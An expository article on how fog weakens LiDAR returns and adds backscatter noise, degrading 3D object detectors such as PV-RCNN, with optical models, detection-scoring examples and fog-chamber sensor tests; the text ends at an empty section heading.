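# How fog degrades LiDAR-based 3D object detection in autonomous vehicles

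## LiDAR, fog and 3D object detectors

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures distance by timing the reflected light. Many self-driving vehicles carry one or more because LiDAR locates surrounding surfaces to within a few centimetres, by day or night. It produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have a position and usually an intensity. A neural network called a 3D object detector turns the point cloud into labelled boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the vehicle's software plans its path around those boxes. Fog droplets weaken the light returning from objects and also reflect light back to the sensor themselves, so the detector receives fewer true points and some false ones.

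### From a laser pulse to a point

Most automotive LiDARs measure time of flight. A laser fires a short pulse in a known direction, and a photodetector waits for light to come back. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the distance as

R = cΔt / 2n

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between sending and receiving, and n is the refractive index of the medium, about 1 for air. The 2 is there because the light covers the distance twice. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. Distance and beam direction together fix the position of one point, and the sensor repeats the measurement in many directions. The Velodyne UltraPuck, the model that Li and colleagues put into fog, does so with 32 lasers over a full circle, up to 20 times a second. Its wavelength is 903 nanometres, in the near infrared.

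*Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* (Rasshofer, Spies and Spies, 2011) gives the typical duration of a LiDAR pulse as 10 to 20 nanoseconds, which makes the pulse 3 to 6 metres long in air. The receiver therefore picks up a signal that rises and falls over time. Engineers call the complete record of this signal the full waveform. The sensor's electronics search it for peaks that stand out from the background noise, and each peak that the sensor reports is called a return. Manufacturers cannot raise weak echoes above the noise just by using a stronger laser, because eye-safety rules limit its power.

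The strength of a LiDAR return depends on the distance to the surface, the surface's reflectivity (the share of incoming light it sends back) and the direction in which it sends that light. Road surfaces and dirty sheet metal scatter light widely, so a little reaches the receiver from almost any angle. Glass and polished lacquer behave more like mirrors and reflect most of it away from the receiver, so a LiDAR can miss a clean car at short range. Number plates, tail lights and road signs are retroreflectors, which send nearly all the light straight back to its source.

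The UltraPuck reports reflectivity on a scale from 0 to 255, with values up to 100 for surfaces that scatter light and higher values for retroreflectors. Li and colleagues measured a car (without its number plate) and a dummy pedestrian at 15 metres in clear air, and both scored between 0 and 35. Cars and pedestrians, the objects that matter most to a driver, are thus fairly dim. Moisture can make them dimmer, because a thin film of water weakens the scattered reflection.

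Intensity is the number a sensor assigns to a point to express the strength of the return, and manufacturers compute it differently. The UltraPuck gives a calibrated estimate of reflectivity. The Velodyne HDL-64E, an older 64-channel sensor, applies an undisclosed internal gain and spreads its values over the full scale at all times, according to *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021). An intensity of 30 can therefore mean different things on different sensors.

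One LiDAR pulse can produce several peaks because the beam widens as it travels, so part of it may strike a pole while the rest continues to the wall behind. Sensors report very few of these peaks. The HDL-64E can give the strongest return and the last one, and typical LiDARs output at most the two or three strongest (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026, *Fog-FWL*). One practical reason is the amount of data. The laboratory sensor used to record full waveforms for *Fog-FWL* takes 700 time samples along each of 204,800 rays, or about 143 million numbers per frame. Keeping three returns per ray would reduce that to about 614,000. In clear air, little is lost by discarding the rest, since most pulses meet a single surface and the strongest peak comes from it. That assumption fails in fog, and commercial sensors do not normally give users the full waveform from which to recover the discarded peaks.

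### Fog and how to measure it

Fog is a cloud at ground level. *What is fog?*, a guide from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, distinguishes several types by how they form, and two of them dominate research on LiDAR. Radiation fog forms on clear, calm nights, when the ground loses heat and cools the air just above it, and it usually clears soon after sunrise. Advection fog forms where moist, warm air moves over a colder surface, such as the sea or snow, and it can last all day. *Light Transmission in Fog* (2019), a study from the French research centre Cerema, gives typical droplet diameters of 1 to 10 micrometres for radiation fog and 10 to 20 for advection fog. In the model that Rasshofer and colleagues use, a strong advection fog has only 20 droplets per cubic centimetre.

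International agreement defines fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, a limit that suits aviation better than roads. The Met Office's *How fog affects travel* suggests 200 metres as a realistic limit for motorists and 50 metres as the threshold for severe disruption to road transport.

In the LiDAR literature, "visibility" usually means the meteorological optical range (MOR). Meteorologists use MOR because visibility in the everyday sense depends on who is looking and at what. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines MOR as the length of path over which the air reduces a parallel beam from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. A smaller MOR means denser fog.

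The definition leads directly to the number that LiDAR models need, the attenuation coefficient α, which says how quickly fog removes light from a beam. Light of initial strength F₀ has the strength

F = F₀ e^(−αx)

after x metres. Setting F/F₀ to 0.05 and x to the MOR gives 0.05 = e^(−α·MOR), and so

MOR = ln 20 / α ≈ 3 / α

An α of 0.06 per metre corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres, 0.03 to about 100 metres and 0.02 to about 150. The formula covers a one-way trip, but a LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice. On the round trip to an object at the MOR, the fog lets through only 5% of 5%, or one part in 400, of the pulse's light.

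MOR refers to visible light, but LiDAR sensors work in the near infrared, so an α taken from the visibility can be somewhat too low for them, mostly in the densest fog. The Cerema researchers measured 4,456 spectra of a halogen lamp through artificial fog with an MOR between 15 and 175 metres. At an MOR of 15 metres, the near-infrared coefficient was up to 1.5 times the visible one, and in lighter fog the ratio stayed below 1.25. Droplet size mattered less, as both fog types weakened light equally at wavelengths up to 1,000 nanometres when the MOR was the same. Attenuation at the two common laser wavelengths, 905 and 1,550 nanometres, differed by less than 10%, so the researchers advised against choosing between them based on fog performance.

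### How PV-RCNN finds objects

A point cloud is an awkward input for a neural network because its points have no fixed order and are dense near the vehicle but sparse far away. Some detectors sort the points into a regular grid, which is fast but blurs their exact positions. Others process the points directly, which preserves the positions but takes more computation. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in *PV-RCNN* (PV stands for point-voxel). The figures below are their settings for KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings.

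The network first divides the space ahead of the vehicle into voxels, 3D cells measuring 5 by 5 centimetres and 10 centimetres high. The space extends 70.4 metres forward, 40 metres to each side and 4 metres from bottom to top, so it contains about 90 million voxels, nearly all of them empty. Each occupied voxel holds the average position and intensity of the points inside it. Sparse 3D convolutions, which skip the empty space, then combine neighbouring voxels and shrink the grid in stages to an eighth of its original resolution.

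The network turns the coarsest grid into a flat overhead map of the scene, with cells 40 centimetres across. In each cell it places two template boxes per class, both of the average size for that class, one pointing forward and one sideways. This gives about 70,000 templates per class. The network scores each template, adjusts it to the data, drops near-duplicates and keeps the best 100 as box proposals.

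The map is too coarse to place a box exactly, so the second stage uses finer data. The network samples 2,048 keypoints from the original point cloud, each time choosing the point farthest from those already chosen, so that the keypoints spread over the whole scene. For each keypoint, it combines information from nearby raw points, the overhead map and the surrounding voxels at four levels of detail. A small subnetwork then estimates whether each keypoint lies on an object and gives likely background points less weight. The sampling considers only position, so it can select points produced by fog. Whether the subnetwork gives these points less weight depends on the training data, which includes no such points if the network was trained only on clear weather.

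The network then refines each proposal. It lays a 6 × 6 × 6 grid of positions inside it and, for each position, collects information from keypoints up to 1.6 metres away, including some outside the box. It uses the information from all 216 positions to correct the box's centre, size and heading.

Finally, each box gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues trained this score to reflect how well a proposal overlaps the real object. The target score is 0 for an overlap of 0.25 or less and 1 for an overlap of 0.75 or more, and it rises linearly in between. The network then removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one.

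In November 2019 PV-RCNN ranked first for cars on the KITTI leaderboard. Its successor PV-RCNN++ runs about three times as fast, according to *Collective PV-RCNN* (2023), which describes the gain in accuracy as slight. *A Survey of Robust 3D Object Detection Methods in Point Clouds* (2022) puts that gain at 4% on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. Both networks are old by the standards of the field, but much of the published work on fog rests on detectors of this generation. Hahner and colleagues tested PV-RCNN alongside four others:

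- PointPillars sorts points into vertical columns without dividing them by height, which allows faster 2D convolutions.
- SECOND works on voxels and, as *Voxel R-CNN* (2020) recounts, introduced sparse 3D convolution to make this efficient.
- PointRCNN generates its proposals from the points themselves and refines them in a second stage.
- Part-A² estimates which part of an object each point belongs to and uses that to place the box.

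### Scoring a detector

To decide whether a box is right, researchers compare it with one that a human annotator has drawn around the real object. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. If a car is 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and the reported box is the same size but 1 metre too far forward, the boxes share 9 cubic metres and together cover 15, so the IoU is 0.6.

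Whether that counts as a detection depends on the threshold. The box would fail the 0.7 threshold that Shi and colleagues used for cars, which is usual on KITTI, but pass the 0.5 threshold that Hahner and colleagues used in their main fog results. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable. A failed box also counts as two errors, a phantom detection (false positive) because it matches no real object well enough, and a missed detection (false negative) for the real car.

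Average precision (AP) combines both kinds of error in a score from 0 to 100. Suppose a set of recordings contains four real cars and a detector reports five boxes. The calculation goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real cars found so far).

| Box | Confidence | Matches a real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
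|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| B | 0.90 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| C | 0.70 | no | 67% | 50% |
| D | 0.60 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| E | 0.30 | no | 60% | 75% |

The common method records the best precision the detector reaches at or above each of 40 evenly spaced recall levels, from 2.5% to 100%. Here the first 20 levels get 100%, the next 10 get 75%, and the last 10 get 0% because the detector never finds the fourth car. The average of these 40 values is the AP, about 69.

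Deleting phantom box E would leave the AP at 69 because E ranks below every correct box. Raising phantom C's confidence to 0.99 would lower the AP to 56. With C unchanged, detecting the fourth car with a confidence of 0.50 would raise the AP to 90. A drop in AP can thus come from missed objects, confident phantoms or boxes that have fallen just below the overlap threshold. Readers cannot tell which from the AP alone, although a missed pedestrian and a phantom car are very different problems for a vehicle.

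Detectors are also less accurate on sparse data in any weather. On Waymo's recordings, PV-RCNN scored an AP of 92 for vehicles within 30 metres and 42 for those beyond 50 metres, where far fewer points land on each vehicle.

### Fog's two effects

Fog removes real points from a LiDAR scan and adds false ones. Attenuation, the loss of laser light to scattering and absorption on the way out and back, weakens the peak that a solid object produces in the returned signal. The object loses points when its peaks fall below the detection threshold or below stronger peaks. Backscatter, the light that droplets send back towards the sensor, can form its own peak, which the sensor reports as a fog noise point where there is no solid object. The two effects reinforce each other because a sensor that keeps only the strongest peaks may keep the fog's and discard the object's. Ikeda and colleagues measured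 this with cars 10 to 20 metres away behind artificial fog. In their hardest recordings, where fog typically cut the peak from a car to less than 40% of its clear-air height, that peak was the strongest on only 11.6% of the rays aimed at the cars, and among the three strongest on 34.9%. Detector scores fall as a result. Hahner and colleagues' PV-RCNN, trained on clear weather, had an average precision (AP) for cars of 77 in clear recordings and 46 in dense fog.

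Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to study how fog leads to driving errors. Optical theory predicts how a laser pulse should behave in fog of a given density. Fog chambers test real sensors at a known visibility, though over short distances. Road recordings capture natural fog in real traffic, but never the same scene with and without it. Synthetic fog, which researchers add to clear recordings by computer, provides that comparison but relies on a model. Driving simulators show how the detector's errors affect braking and collisions. Other evidence comes from trials of remedies, such as noise filters and added radar, and from the experience of robotaxi companies that operate in foggy cities.

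## The physics of a laser pulse in fog

Many calculations of how fog affects automotive LiDAR are based on a model that Rasshofer and colleagues published in 2011. It predicts the signal a sensor receives in rain, fog or snow, and they fed its output to a bench device that plays such signals to a sensor under test. In 2021, Hahner and colleagues adapted the model to convert a point measured in clear air into the point that the same sensor would report in fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) both still use that version to simulate fog in LiDAR data.

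### An object and a cloud in the same beam

The model describes the power P that reaches the receiver as a function of distance R, which stands for arrival time:

P(R) = C ∫ P_T(t) · H(R − ct/2) dt

P_T(t) is the power of the outgoing pulse at time t after its start. H describes how strongly the scene at a given distance sends light back, and C combines fixed properties of the sensor, such as lens size. The integral is needed because the pulse takes time to leave the laser, so light from the front of the pulse that is reflected from farther away reaches the sensor at the same time as light from the back that is reflected from nearer.

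Rasshofer and colleagues model the pulse as P₀ sin²(πt/2τ), which rises smoothly from zero to a peak power P₀ and returns to zero after a time 2τ. Hahner and colleagues assume a τ of 20 nanoseconds for the Velodyne HDL-64E, so at any instant the receiver collects light from a slice of air up to 6 metres deep. Simpler LiDAR equations treat the pulse as instantaneous, which works for distant objects but fails in the first 5 to 15 metres, where scattering by fog matters most.

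A solid surface is a hard target, which reflects the pulse at a single distance R₀. In clear air it produces a peak of height

P_clear = C P₀ β₀ / R₀²

The R₀² is there because the reflected light spreads out on its way back. β₀ describes how well the surface reflects. For a surface that scatters light evenly it equals Γ/π, where Γ is the reflectivity. Fog leaves the shape and position of this peak alone and only lowers it:

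P_hard = P_clear · e^(−2αR₀)

Here α is the attenuation coefficient, and the 2 accounts for the round trip.

The fog itself is a soft target, which reflects the pulse all along its path. Its contribution is

P_soft(R) = C P₀ β ∫ sin²(πt/2τ) · ξ(r) · e^(−2αr) / r² dt, with r = R − ct/2

The integral runs over the duration of the pulse and counts only fog in front of the object, where r is smaller than R₀. Light returning from a thin layer of fog at distance r is weakened by the fog in front of that layer, a factor of e^(−2αr), and by spreading, a factor of 1/r². The factor ξ(r) is the crossover function, explained in the next part. The backscatter coefficient β is the share of the light that a metre of fog sends back towards the sensor, per steradian (the unit of solid angle). Rasshofer and colleagues set it to 0.046/MOR, and Hahner and colleagues kept that value. At a visibility of 50 metres,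 β is 0.00092. The integral has no exact solution, so a computer evaluates it numerically.

The received signal is the sum of the two contributions, typically a broad hump from the fog close to the sensor and a narrower peak from the object further out. *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain* (Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same two-peaked form in signals recorded from a detector with an oscilloscope. In the model, the sensor reports whichever peak is higher. If the fog's peak is higher, the point appears in mid-air a few metres from the vehicle instead of on the object.

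### The blind zone near the sensor

Without ξ(r), the 1/r² in the fog integral would grow without limit as r approaches zero, and fog touching the lens would drown everything else. In many LiDARs the laser and the receiver sit side by side and look in parallel directions. Very near the sensor, the laser beam lies outside the receiver's field of view, so the receiver cannot see the fog that the beam lights up. The crossover function gives the share of the beam that the receiver can see. It is 0 up to a distance R₁, where the beam first enters the field of view, and 1 from a distance R₂, where the whole beam lies inside it. Rasshofer and colleagues derive both distances from the geometry:

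R₁ = (d − ρ_T − ρ_R) / (tan(γ_T/2) + tan(γ_R/2))

R₂ = (d + ρ_T − ρ_R) / (tan(γ_R/2) − tan(γ_T/2))

The centres of the transmitter and receiver openings are a distance d apart, and the openings have radii ρ_T and ρ_R. The beam widens by an angle γ_T and the receiver's field of view by γ_R. If d = 5 cm, ρ_T = 1 cm, ρ_R = 2 cm, γ_T = 0.2° and γ_R = 1°, the beam starts to enter the field of view at 1.9 metres and is entirely inside it from 5.7 metres.

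The fog's peak forms around this zone, where the overlap is growing and the other factors are shrinking. A longer blind zone therefore makes the peak lower and more distant. Some sensors send and receive through the same optics and have no blind zone. Rasshofer and colleagues warn that droplets or snowflakes close to these sensors return surprisingly high power, which can easily overload the receiver.

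Manufacturers do not generally publish R₁ and R₂. Rasshofer and colleagues put R₂ below 10 metres for most sensors. Hahner and colleagues, citing the HDL-64E's manual, put it below 2 metres, and they replaced the exact overlap of two circles with a straight line from 0 to 1.

### How far the sensor can see

Attenuation alone already costs a LiDAR most of its range. Suppose that a sensor can just detect a certain surface at a distance R_max in clear air. If the detection threshold stays the same in fog, the surface disappears at the distance R where its weakened return falls to that threshold:

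e^(−2αR) / R² = 1 / R_max², or R² e^(2αR) = R_max²

For an R_max of 120 metres, solving this numerically gives:

| Visibility | α per metre | Range in fog | Return from an object at 30 m, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.020 | 47 m | 30% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 38 m | 17% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 26 m | 3% |

In the middle row, a surface 38 metres away in clear air returns about ten times as much light as the same surface at 120 metres. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres removes about nine tenths of that light, leaving roughly what the surface would return from 120 metres in clear air. In all three rows, the range is far shorter than the visibility.

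Exponential attenuation also limits how much a better sensor helps in fog. Doubling the clear-air range from 120 to 240 metres would increase the range at a visibility of 50 metres only from 26 to 33 metres. For the same reason, a darker surface reduces the range less in fog. Halving the reflectivity cuts the range from 120 to 85 metres in clear air, but only from 26 to 22 metres in this fog.

A fixed threshold is a simplification. Li and colleagues note that many LiDARs use adaptive thresholds, which follow the background noise in the signal. If scattered light raises that background, the threshold also rises and the detection range is shorter than in the table.

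### When the fog's peak is higher

An object can remain above the detection threshold and still disappear from the point cloud if the fog produces a higher peak. The object's peak falls with distance as e^(−2αR₀)/R₀². The fog's peak forms within the first few metres, so it stays the same whether the object behind it is 15 or 50 metres away. Beyond some distance, the crossover distance, the fog's peak must therefore be the higher of the two. (The crossover function ξ is a separate quantity, despite the name.)

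To find this distance, write J for the highest value of the fog integral, taken over distance instead of time. The sensor reports fog when

βJ > (Γ/π) · e^(−2αR₀) / R₀²

which rearranges to

R₀ e^(αR₀) > √(Γ / πβJ)

A dark surface has a small Γ, so it satisfies the condition at a shorter distance. The laser's power does not appear in the condition because it raises both peaks by the same factor. A stronger laser increases the range at which an object's return clears the threshold, but it does not change the crossover distance.

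Denser fog weakens an object's return more than it strengthens the fog's own. When visibility drops from 100 metres to 50, β doubles, but the peak of the fog's return less than doubles because the denser fog also attenuates its own backscatter. The return from an object 30 metres away falls to a sixth of its earlier strength.

The table below shows how much the results depend on the blind zone. It uses a τ of 20 nanoseconds, a β of 0.046/MOR and a linear crossover function. The three reflectivities come from the test plates used by Rasshofer and colleagues: 0.07 for a dark surface, 0.2 for a normal one and 4 for a highly reflective one. A retroreflector's value can exceed 1 because reflectivity is measured relative to a surface that scatters light evenly.

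| Blind zone (R₁ to R₂) | Visibility | Dark surface | Normal surface | Highly reflective surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 m | 100 m | 9 m | 13 m | 33 m |
| 1 to 2 m | 50 m | 6 m | 9 m | 20 m |
| 2 to 10 m | 100 m | 21 m | 28 m | 55 m |
| 2 to 10 m | 50 m | 14 m | 18 m | 33 m |

These crossover distances come from the model, not from measurements. Both blind zones are plausible, but the choice between them changes the distance at which the fog's peak overtakes a normal surface's by roughly a factor of two. The order of the surfaces and the effect of denser fog are the same in every row. A sensor in last-return mode can detect an object even when the fog's peak is stronger, because the object's peak arrives later, but only while the object's peak still exceeds the detection threshold.

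The crossover also explains why fog noise is spread unevenly around a vehicle. When a beam hits a nearby wall, the sensor reports the wall because its peak is stronger than the fog's, but in open space the fog produces the only peak, so the sensor reports the fog.

### Where the assumptions fail

Rasshofer and colleagues checked the model by recording the signal returned from real fog at visibilities of roughly 50, 100, 150 and 200 metres and comparing it with simulations over the first 30 metres. They report very good agreement. For solid targets of known reflectivity, the predicted signal was accurate to about 10–20%. The fog comparison used relative units, so it supports the shape of the fog's hump and how it changes with visibility more than its absolute height. Rasshofer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the simplified overlap function, uneven power across the beam and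 the assumption of uniform fog.

The assumption that fog is uniform matters because two fogs can weaken an object's return equally and still produce different noise. If a car is 30 metres away behind a bank of fog that extends from 15 to 25 metres, with a visibility of 20 metres inside the bank and clear air elsewhere, its return falls to 5% of its clear-air strength. Uniform fog with a visibility of 60 metres would weaken the return by the same amount. But the noise from the uniform fog would peak just in front of the sensor, whereas the noise from the bank would peak at the bank's near edge, beyond 15 metres. Rasshofer and colleagues found fog density very hard to predict because it varied strongly across the field of view and over time. Spray from other vehicles made the droplets near the road surface even more uneven. The researchers suggested that it could make more sense to start from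 recorded signals and use the model to scale them to other conditions.

Ikeda and colleagues built their 2026 simulator to address this problem. It models a plume of fog that starts at one side of a virtual scene and drifts, spreads and thins across the line of sight, so neighbouring rays cross different amounts of fog.

The model also assumes single scattering: light deflected by a droplet either goes straight back to the sensor or is lost. This is reasonable in thin fog over short distances. At a visibility of 50 metres, however, light travels only 17 metres on average before hitting a droplet, so it would hit about 3.6 droplets on the 60-metre round trip to an object 30 metres away. Large droplets deflect most light only slightly, so some of it stays close to the beam, reaches the object and returns. The formula treats that light as lost, so it can underestimate the strength of the object's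 return. Other light bounces between droplets and arrives late, which spreads the fog's hump over a greater distance.

How much of this light a sensor picks up depends on its field of view. Meteorologists have the same problem with ceilometers, upward-pointing LiDARs that measure cloud height. In a thesis on calibrating them, Hopkin corrects for multiple scattering by an amount that varies with range and the instrument's optics. Ikeda and colleagues instead trace light along many scattered paths, including those where fog deflects it onto an object. Models that apply the same fog formula to every ray leave those paths out.

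The third uncertain step is the receiver. Hahner and colleagues assume that the intensity a sensor reports is proportional to the height of the peak. To mimic the HDL-64E's undisclosed gain, they stretched all the intensities back over the full scale after adding fog. Receivers that count single photons depart further from proportionality. In the receiver model that Ikeda and colleagues use, the chance that a detector element registers light is

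1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the average number of photons that reach it in one time step. Tripling λ from 1 to 3 raises the chance only from 63% to 95%. An element that has just registered a photon also stays blind for a short time. Strong backscatter can thus suppress a peak that arrives soon after it, which a simple comparison of two peak heights cannot capture. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, from 2023, deals with the receiver by simulating the signal over time, so that developers can study how detectors and peak-detection algorithms respond to it. Its simulation covers both rain and fog, and the study compares the predicted attenuation and signal-to-noise ratio with real measurements.

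Hahner and colleagues had to fill these gaps by fitting. They set β₀ to 10⁻⁶/π for every point because that gave intensities similar to those in real foggy recordings. The value is better understood as a scaling constant than as a physical reflectivity, since a surface with that β₀ would reflect a millionth of the light, while the dark test plate of Rasshofer and colleagues reflects 7%. The fitted value also has to compensate for a factor of 2/c that the integration over time produces but Hahner and colleagues' formula for the object's peak leaves out.

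Because β₀ is fixed, the algorithm calculates the laser's power from each point's clear-air intensity. It therefore attributes a dim point to a weak pulse and scales the fog's return down in proportion. The intensity then cancels when the algorithm compares the two peaks, so the crossover distance is the same for a dark coat as for a road sign. In the underlying physics, it is shorter for the coat. The adapted model helps explain why fog noise gathers near the sensor and in open directions, but it predicts poorly the exact distance at which a particular object vanishes.

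### Droplet size and wavelength

The coefficients α and β both depend on how individual droplets scatter light. Mie theory, an exact solution for light striking a small sphere, describes this scattering using a size parameter, 2πr/λ, where r is the droplet's radius and λ now stands for the wavelength. For a droplet of radius 10 micrometres, the size parameter is 69 at 905 nanometres and 41 at 1,550 nanometres.

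Adding up all the droplets in a cubic metre of fog gives the attenuation coefficient:

α = Σ n Q π r²

Here n is the number of droplets of each size, πr² is the area a droplet presents to the beam, and Q is its scattering efficiency. For droplets much larger than the wavelength, Q approaches 2, so a droplet removes twice as much light from the beam as falls on it. Half of that light strikes the droplet, and the other half bends around its edge.

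The strong advection fog described by Rasshofer and colleagues has 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, and their most common radius is 10 micrometres. The average of r² is about 222 square micrometres. With Q at 2, the extinction coefficient is 0.028 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of a little over 100 metres. This result does not depend on the wavelength as long as the droplets are large enough for Q to stay near 2.

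In 2001, Kim, McArthur and Korevaar, in *Comparison of laser beam propagation at 785 nm and 1550 nm*, used this reasoning to correct a belief among engineers who send data through the air by laser. A widely used formula predicted that 1,550 nanometres would get through fog better. For visibilities below a kilometre, it rested on measurements whose value was already in doubt. The full Mie calculation gave different results:

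| Conditions | α at 785 nm, per km | α at 1,550 nm, per km |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog (most common radius 10 µm) | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Moderate fog (2 µm) | 8.93 | 9.71 |
| Marine haze (0.05 µm) | 0.102 | 0.074 |
| Continental haze (0.07 µm) | 0.034 | 0.015 |

Light at 1,550 nanometres has an advantage over light at 905 nanometres only in haze, where the particles are smaller than the wavelength, but haze barely weakens either. In moderate fog, the longer wavelength does slightly worse because the extinction efficiency Q rises well above 2 for droplets only a little larger than the wavelength. Kutila and colleagues also measured no less attenuation at 1,550 nanometres than at 905.

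Backscatter follows a similar pattern. Water absorbs more light at 1,550 nanometres than at 905, which could weaken the fog's return. Westbrook, Hogan and colleagues (2010), who used this effect to measure drizzle, put the start of the effect at drops of about 50 micrometres, and fog droplets are generally smaller than that.

Mie theory also casts doubt on the formula β = 0.046/MOR. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*, criticise a fixed link between β and visibility and calculate β from droplet sizes instead. For strong advection fog they get 0.0202, against 0.0011 from the formula. Most of that gap probably comes from a difference in units. Their Mie value appears to cover all directions, and dividing it by 4π gives 0.0016 per steradian. They also assign this fog a visibility of 40 metres, but their α of 0.029 corresponds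 to about 103 metres, for which the formula gives 0.00045. After both adjustments, the Mie value is between three and four times the formula's.

Work on clouds suggests the same factor. Hopkin and Charlton-Perez (2019) calibrate ceilometers with an attenuation-to-backscatter ratio of 18.8 steradians for cloud droplets. If fog droplets behave the same way, β should be about 0.16/MOR, roughly 3.5 times the value in the model. In the table, that would reduce the crossover distance for a normal surface from 18 metres to 13 at a visibility of 50 metres with the longer blind zone. Rasshofer and colleagues compared fog signals only in relative units, so their check could not have revealed an error of this kind.

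The appeal of 1,550 nanometres is mainly that eye-safety limits allow more power, 20 times as much as at 905 nanometres according to Kutila and colleagues. By the range equation, that increase would extend the range at a visibility of 50 metres from 26 metres to about 42, whereas in clear air it would multiply the range by about 4.5. The extra power would also make the fog's peak 20 times brighter, so a sensor that reports only the strongest return would gain no range beyond the crossover distance.

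Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz loses almost nothing to scattering in fog because its wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data free of fog. Mid-infrared wavelengths lie between those of radar and conventional LiDAR. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) tested a LiDAR at 3 to 3.7 micrometres in mist from a generator and found that it kept working in mist that pushed a 1.55-micrometre signal below the noise. The study attributes this to weaker scattering at longer wavelengths, a trend that holds for particles smaller than the wavelength. A droplet with a radius of 10 micrometres still has a size parameter of about 18 at 3.5 micrometres, so Mie theory predicts a much smaller benefit in advection fog than in a fine mist.

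## Measurements in fog chambers and artificial fog

In a fog chamber, researchers set the visibility, place a target at a known distance and record whether a real sensor detects it. This tests the whole sensor, including the peak-finding electronics, whose details manufacturers keep secret. Many of the published results for automotive LiDAR come from one chamber, which Cerema runs in Clermont-Ferrand in central France.

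### The Cerema chamber

The chamber is 31 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2.3 metres high, according to *Light Transmission in Fog*. Nozzles spray water into it under high pressure. Operators imitate either radiation fog or advection fog by switching between tap water and demineralised water, which changes the droplet size. They determine visibility with a transmissometer, which measures how much of a light beam gets through the fog. They can hold visibility steady at values from 10 to 100 metres, or stop spraying and let the droplets evaporate. In one run by Li and colleagues, visibility rose from 10 metres to more than 300 metres in about ten minutes.

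A single visibility figure describes the fog in front of a sensor only if the fog is uniform, which Li and colleagues assumed. Montalban, Reymann and colleagues found uneven fog in the same chamber and linked it to the pumps, which feed the nozzles from one end (*A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, 2021). Fog with a nominal visibility of 40 metres may therefore be denser at one end of the chamber than at the other.

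The chamber's length also limits the fog densities in which a sensor's range can be measured. By the range equation, a sensor that detects a bright board at 120 metres in clear air loses it within the chamber's 30 metres only if visibility is below about 65 metres. In lighter fog, the sensor detects the board all the way to the far wall, so the test shows only that its range is more than 30 metres. Fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres already hampers drivers, but the chamber is too short to measure how far a LiDAR detects a bright object in it. Dark objects disappear at shorter distances, so their detection range can be measured in lighter fog too.

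### How far four sensors could see

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2018), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four 905-nanometre sensors in the chamber. Two were 64-channel Velodynes, the older HDL-64S2 and the newer HDL-64S3D. The other two were four-layer Ibeo sensors, the LUX and the LUX HD. The LUX HD is a version of the LUX for combine harvesters, with a modified lens and a tinted cover to cope with dust.

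To measure the maximum viewing distance, a person moved a 50 by 50 centimetre board along the chamber. The board hung on a pole 1.5 metres from the person's body, so that the two stayed separate in the point cloud. The distance was taken from the last point that a sensor reported on the board. The comparison of all four sensors used a nearly white board (90% reflectivity) in fog with large droplets.

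When visibility fell below 40 metres, every sensor's maximum detection range for the board was well under 25 metres. This agrees with the range equation, which predicts 22 metres at a visibility of 40 metres for a sensor with a clear-air range of 120 metres. That is the HDL-64's specified range for a surface with 80% reflectivity. The older Velodyne had the shortest range. The ranges of the other three sensors were within half a metre of each other despite their different designs. Bijelic and colleagues attribute this similarity partly to the eye-safety limit on all manufacturers at this wavelength.

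Even this short range is an upper bound. The boards got wet in the fog, and Bijelic and colleagues did not dry them with heaters because that would have disturbed the fog. A film of water makes a surface slightly mirror-like, and the boards always faced the sensor, so they may have reflected more light back to it than dry boards would have. Most panels on a car are tilted, so when wet they are more likely to reflect light away from the sensor.

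The researchers also recorded a street scene with a parked car, pedestrian dummies, a loose tyre and a traffic sign. Both Ibeo sensors detected every target at visibilities of 36 metres or more, while the Velodynes still had difficulty detecting the more distant ones. Droplet size had a modest effect. At a visibility of about 13 metres, all four sensors performed worse in small droplets than in large ones, but in lighter fog they performed equally well or slightly better in small droplets.

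All the sensors picked up a cloud of fog noise points close to the vehicle. The LUX HD picked up fewer than the LUX, so a sensor's optics can reduce this noise. Heinzler, Schindler and colleagues (2019) recorded moving cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the same chamber with a Velodyne VLP-16 and a Valeo Scala, at visibilities of 20 to 60 metres. In *Weather Influence and Classification with Automotive Lidar Sensors*, they argue that the noise is a lesser problem than the loss of range, because software can delete the noise points but cannot restore the range.

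Fog can hide a pedestrian from LiDAR even at very short distances. Kutila and colleagues scored two LiDARs, an Ibeo Lux and a Velodyne Puck, on how many of the expected points they returned from typical road objects. In clear air, both gave a good outline of a pedestrian dummy 12 metres away. When visibility fell to 40 metres, the dummy appeared only intermittently in both point clouds, and at 15 metres' visibility it disappeared from both. A short-range radar beside them detected a traffic sign 20 metres away in both fogs, but it never detected the dummy, even in clear air.

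### Changing the sensor's settings

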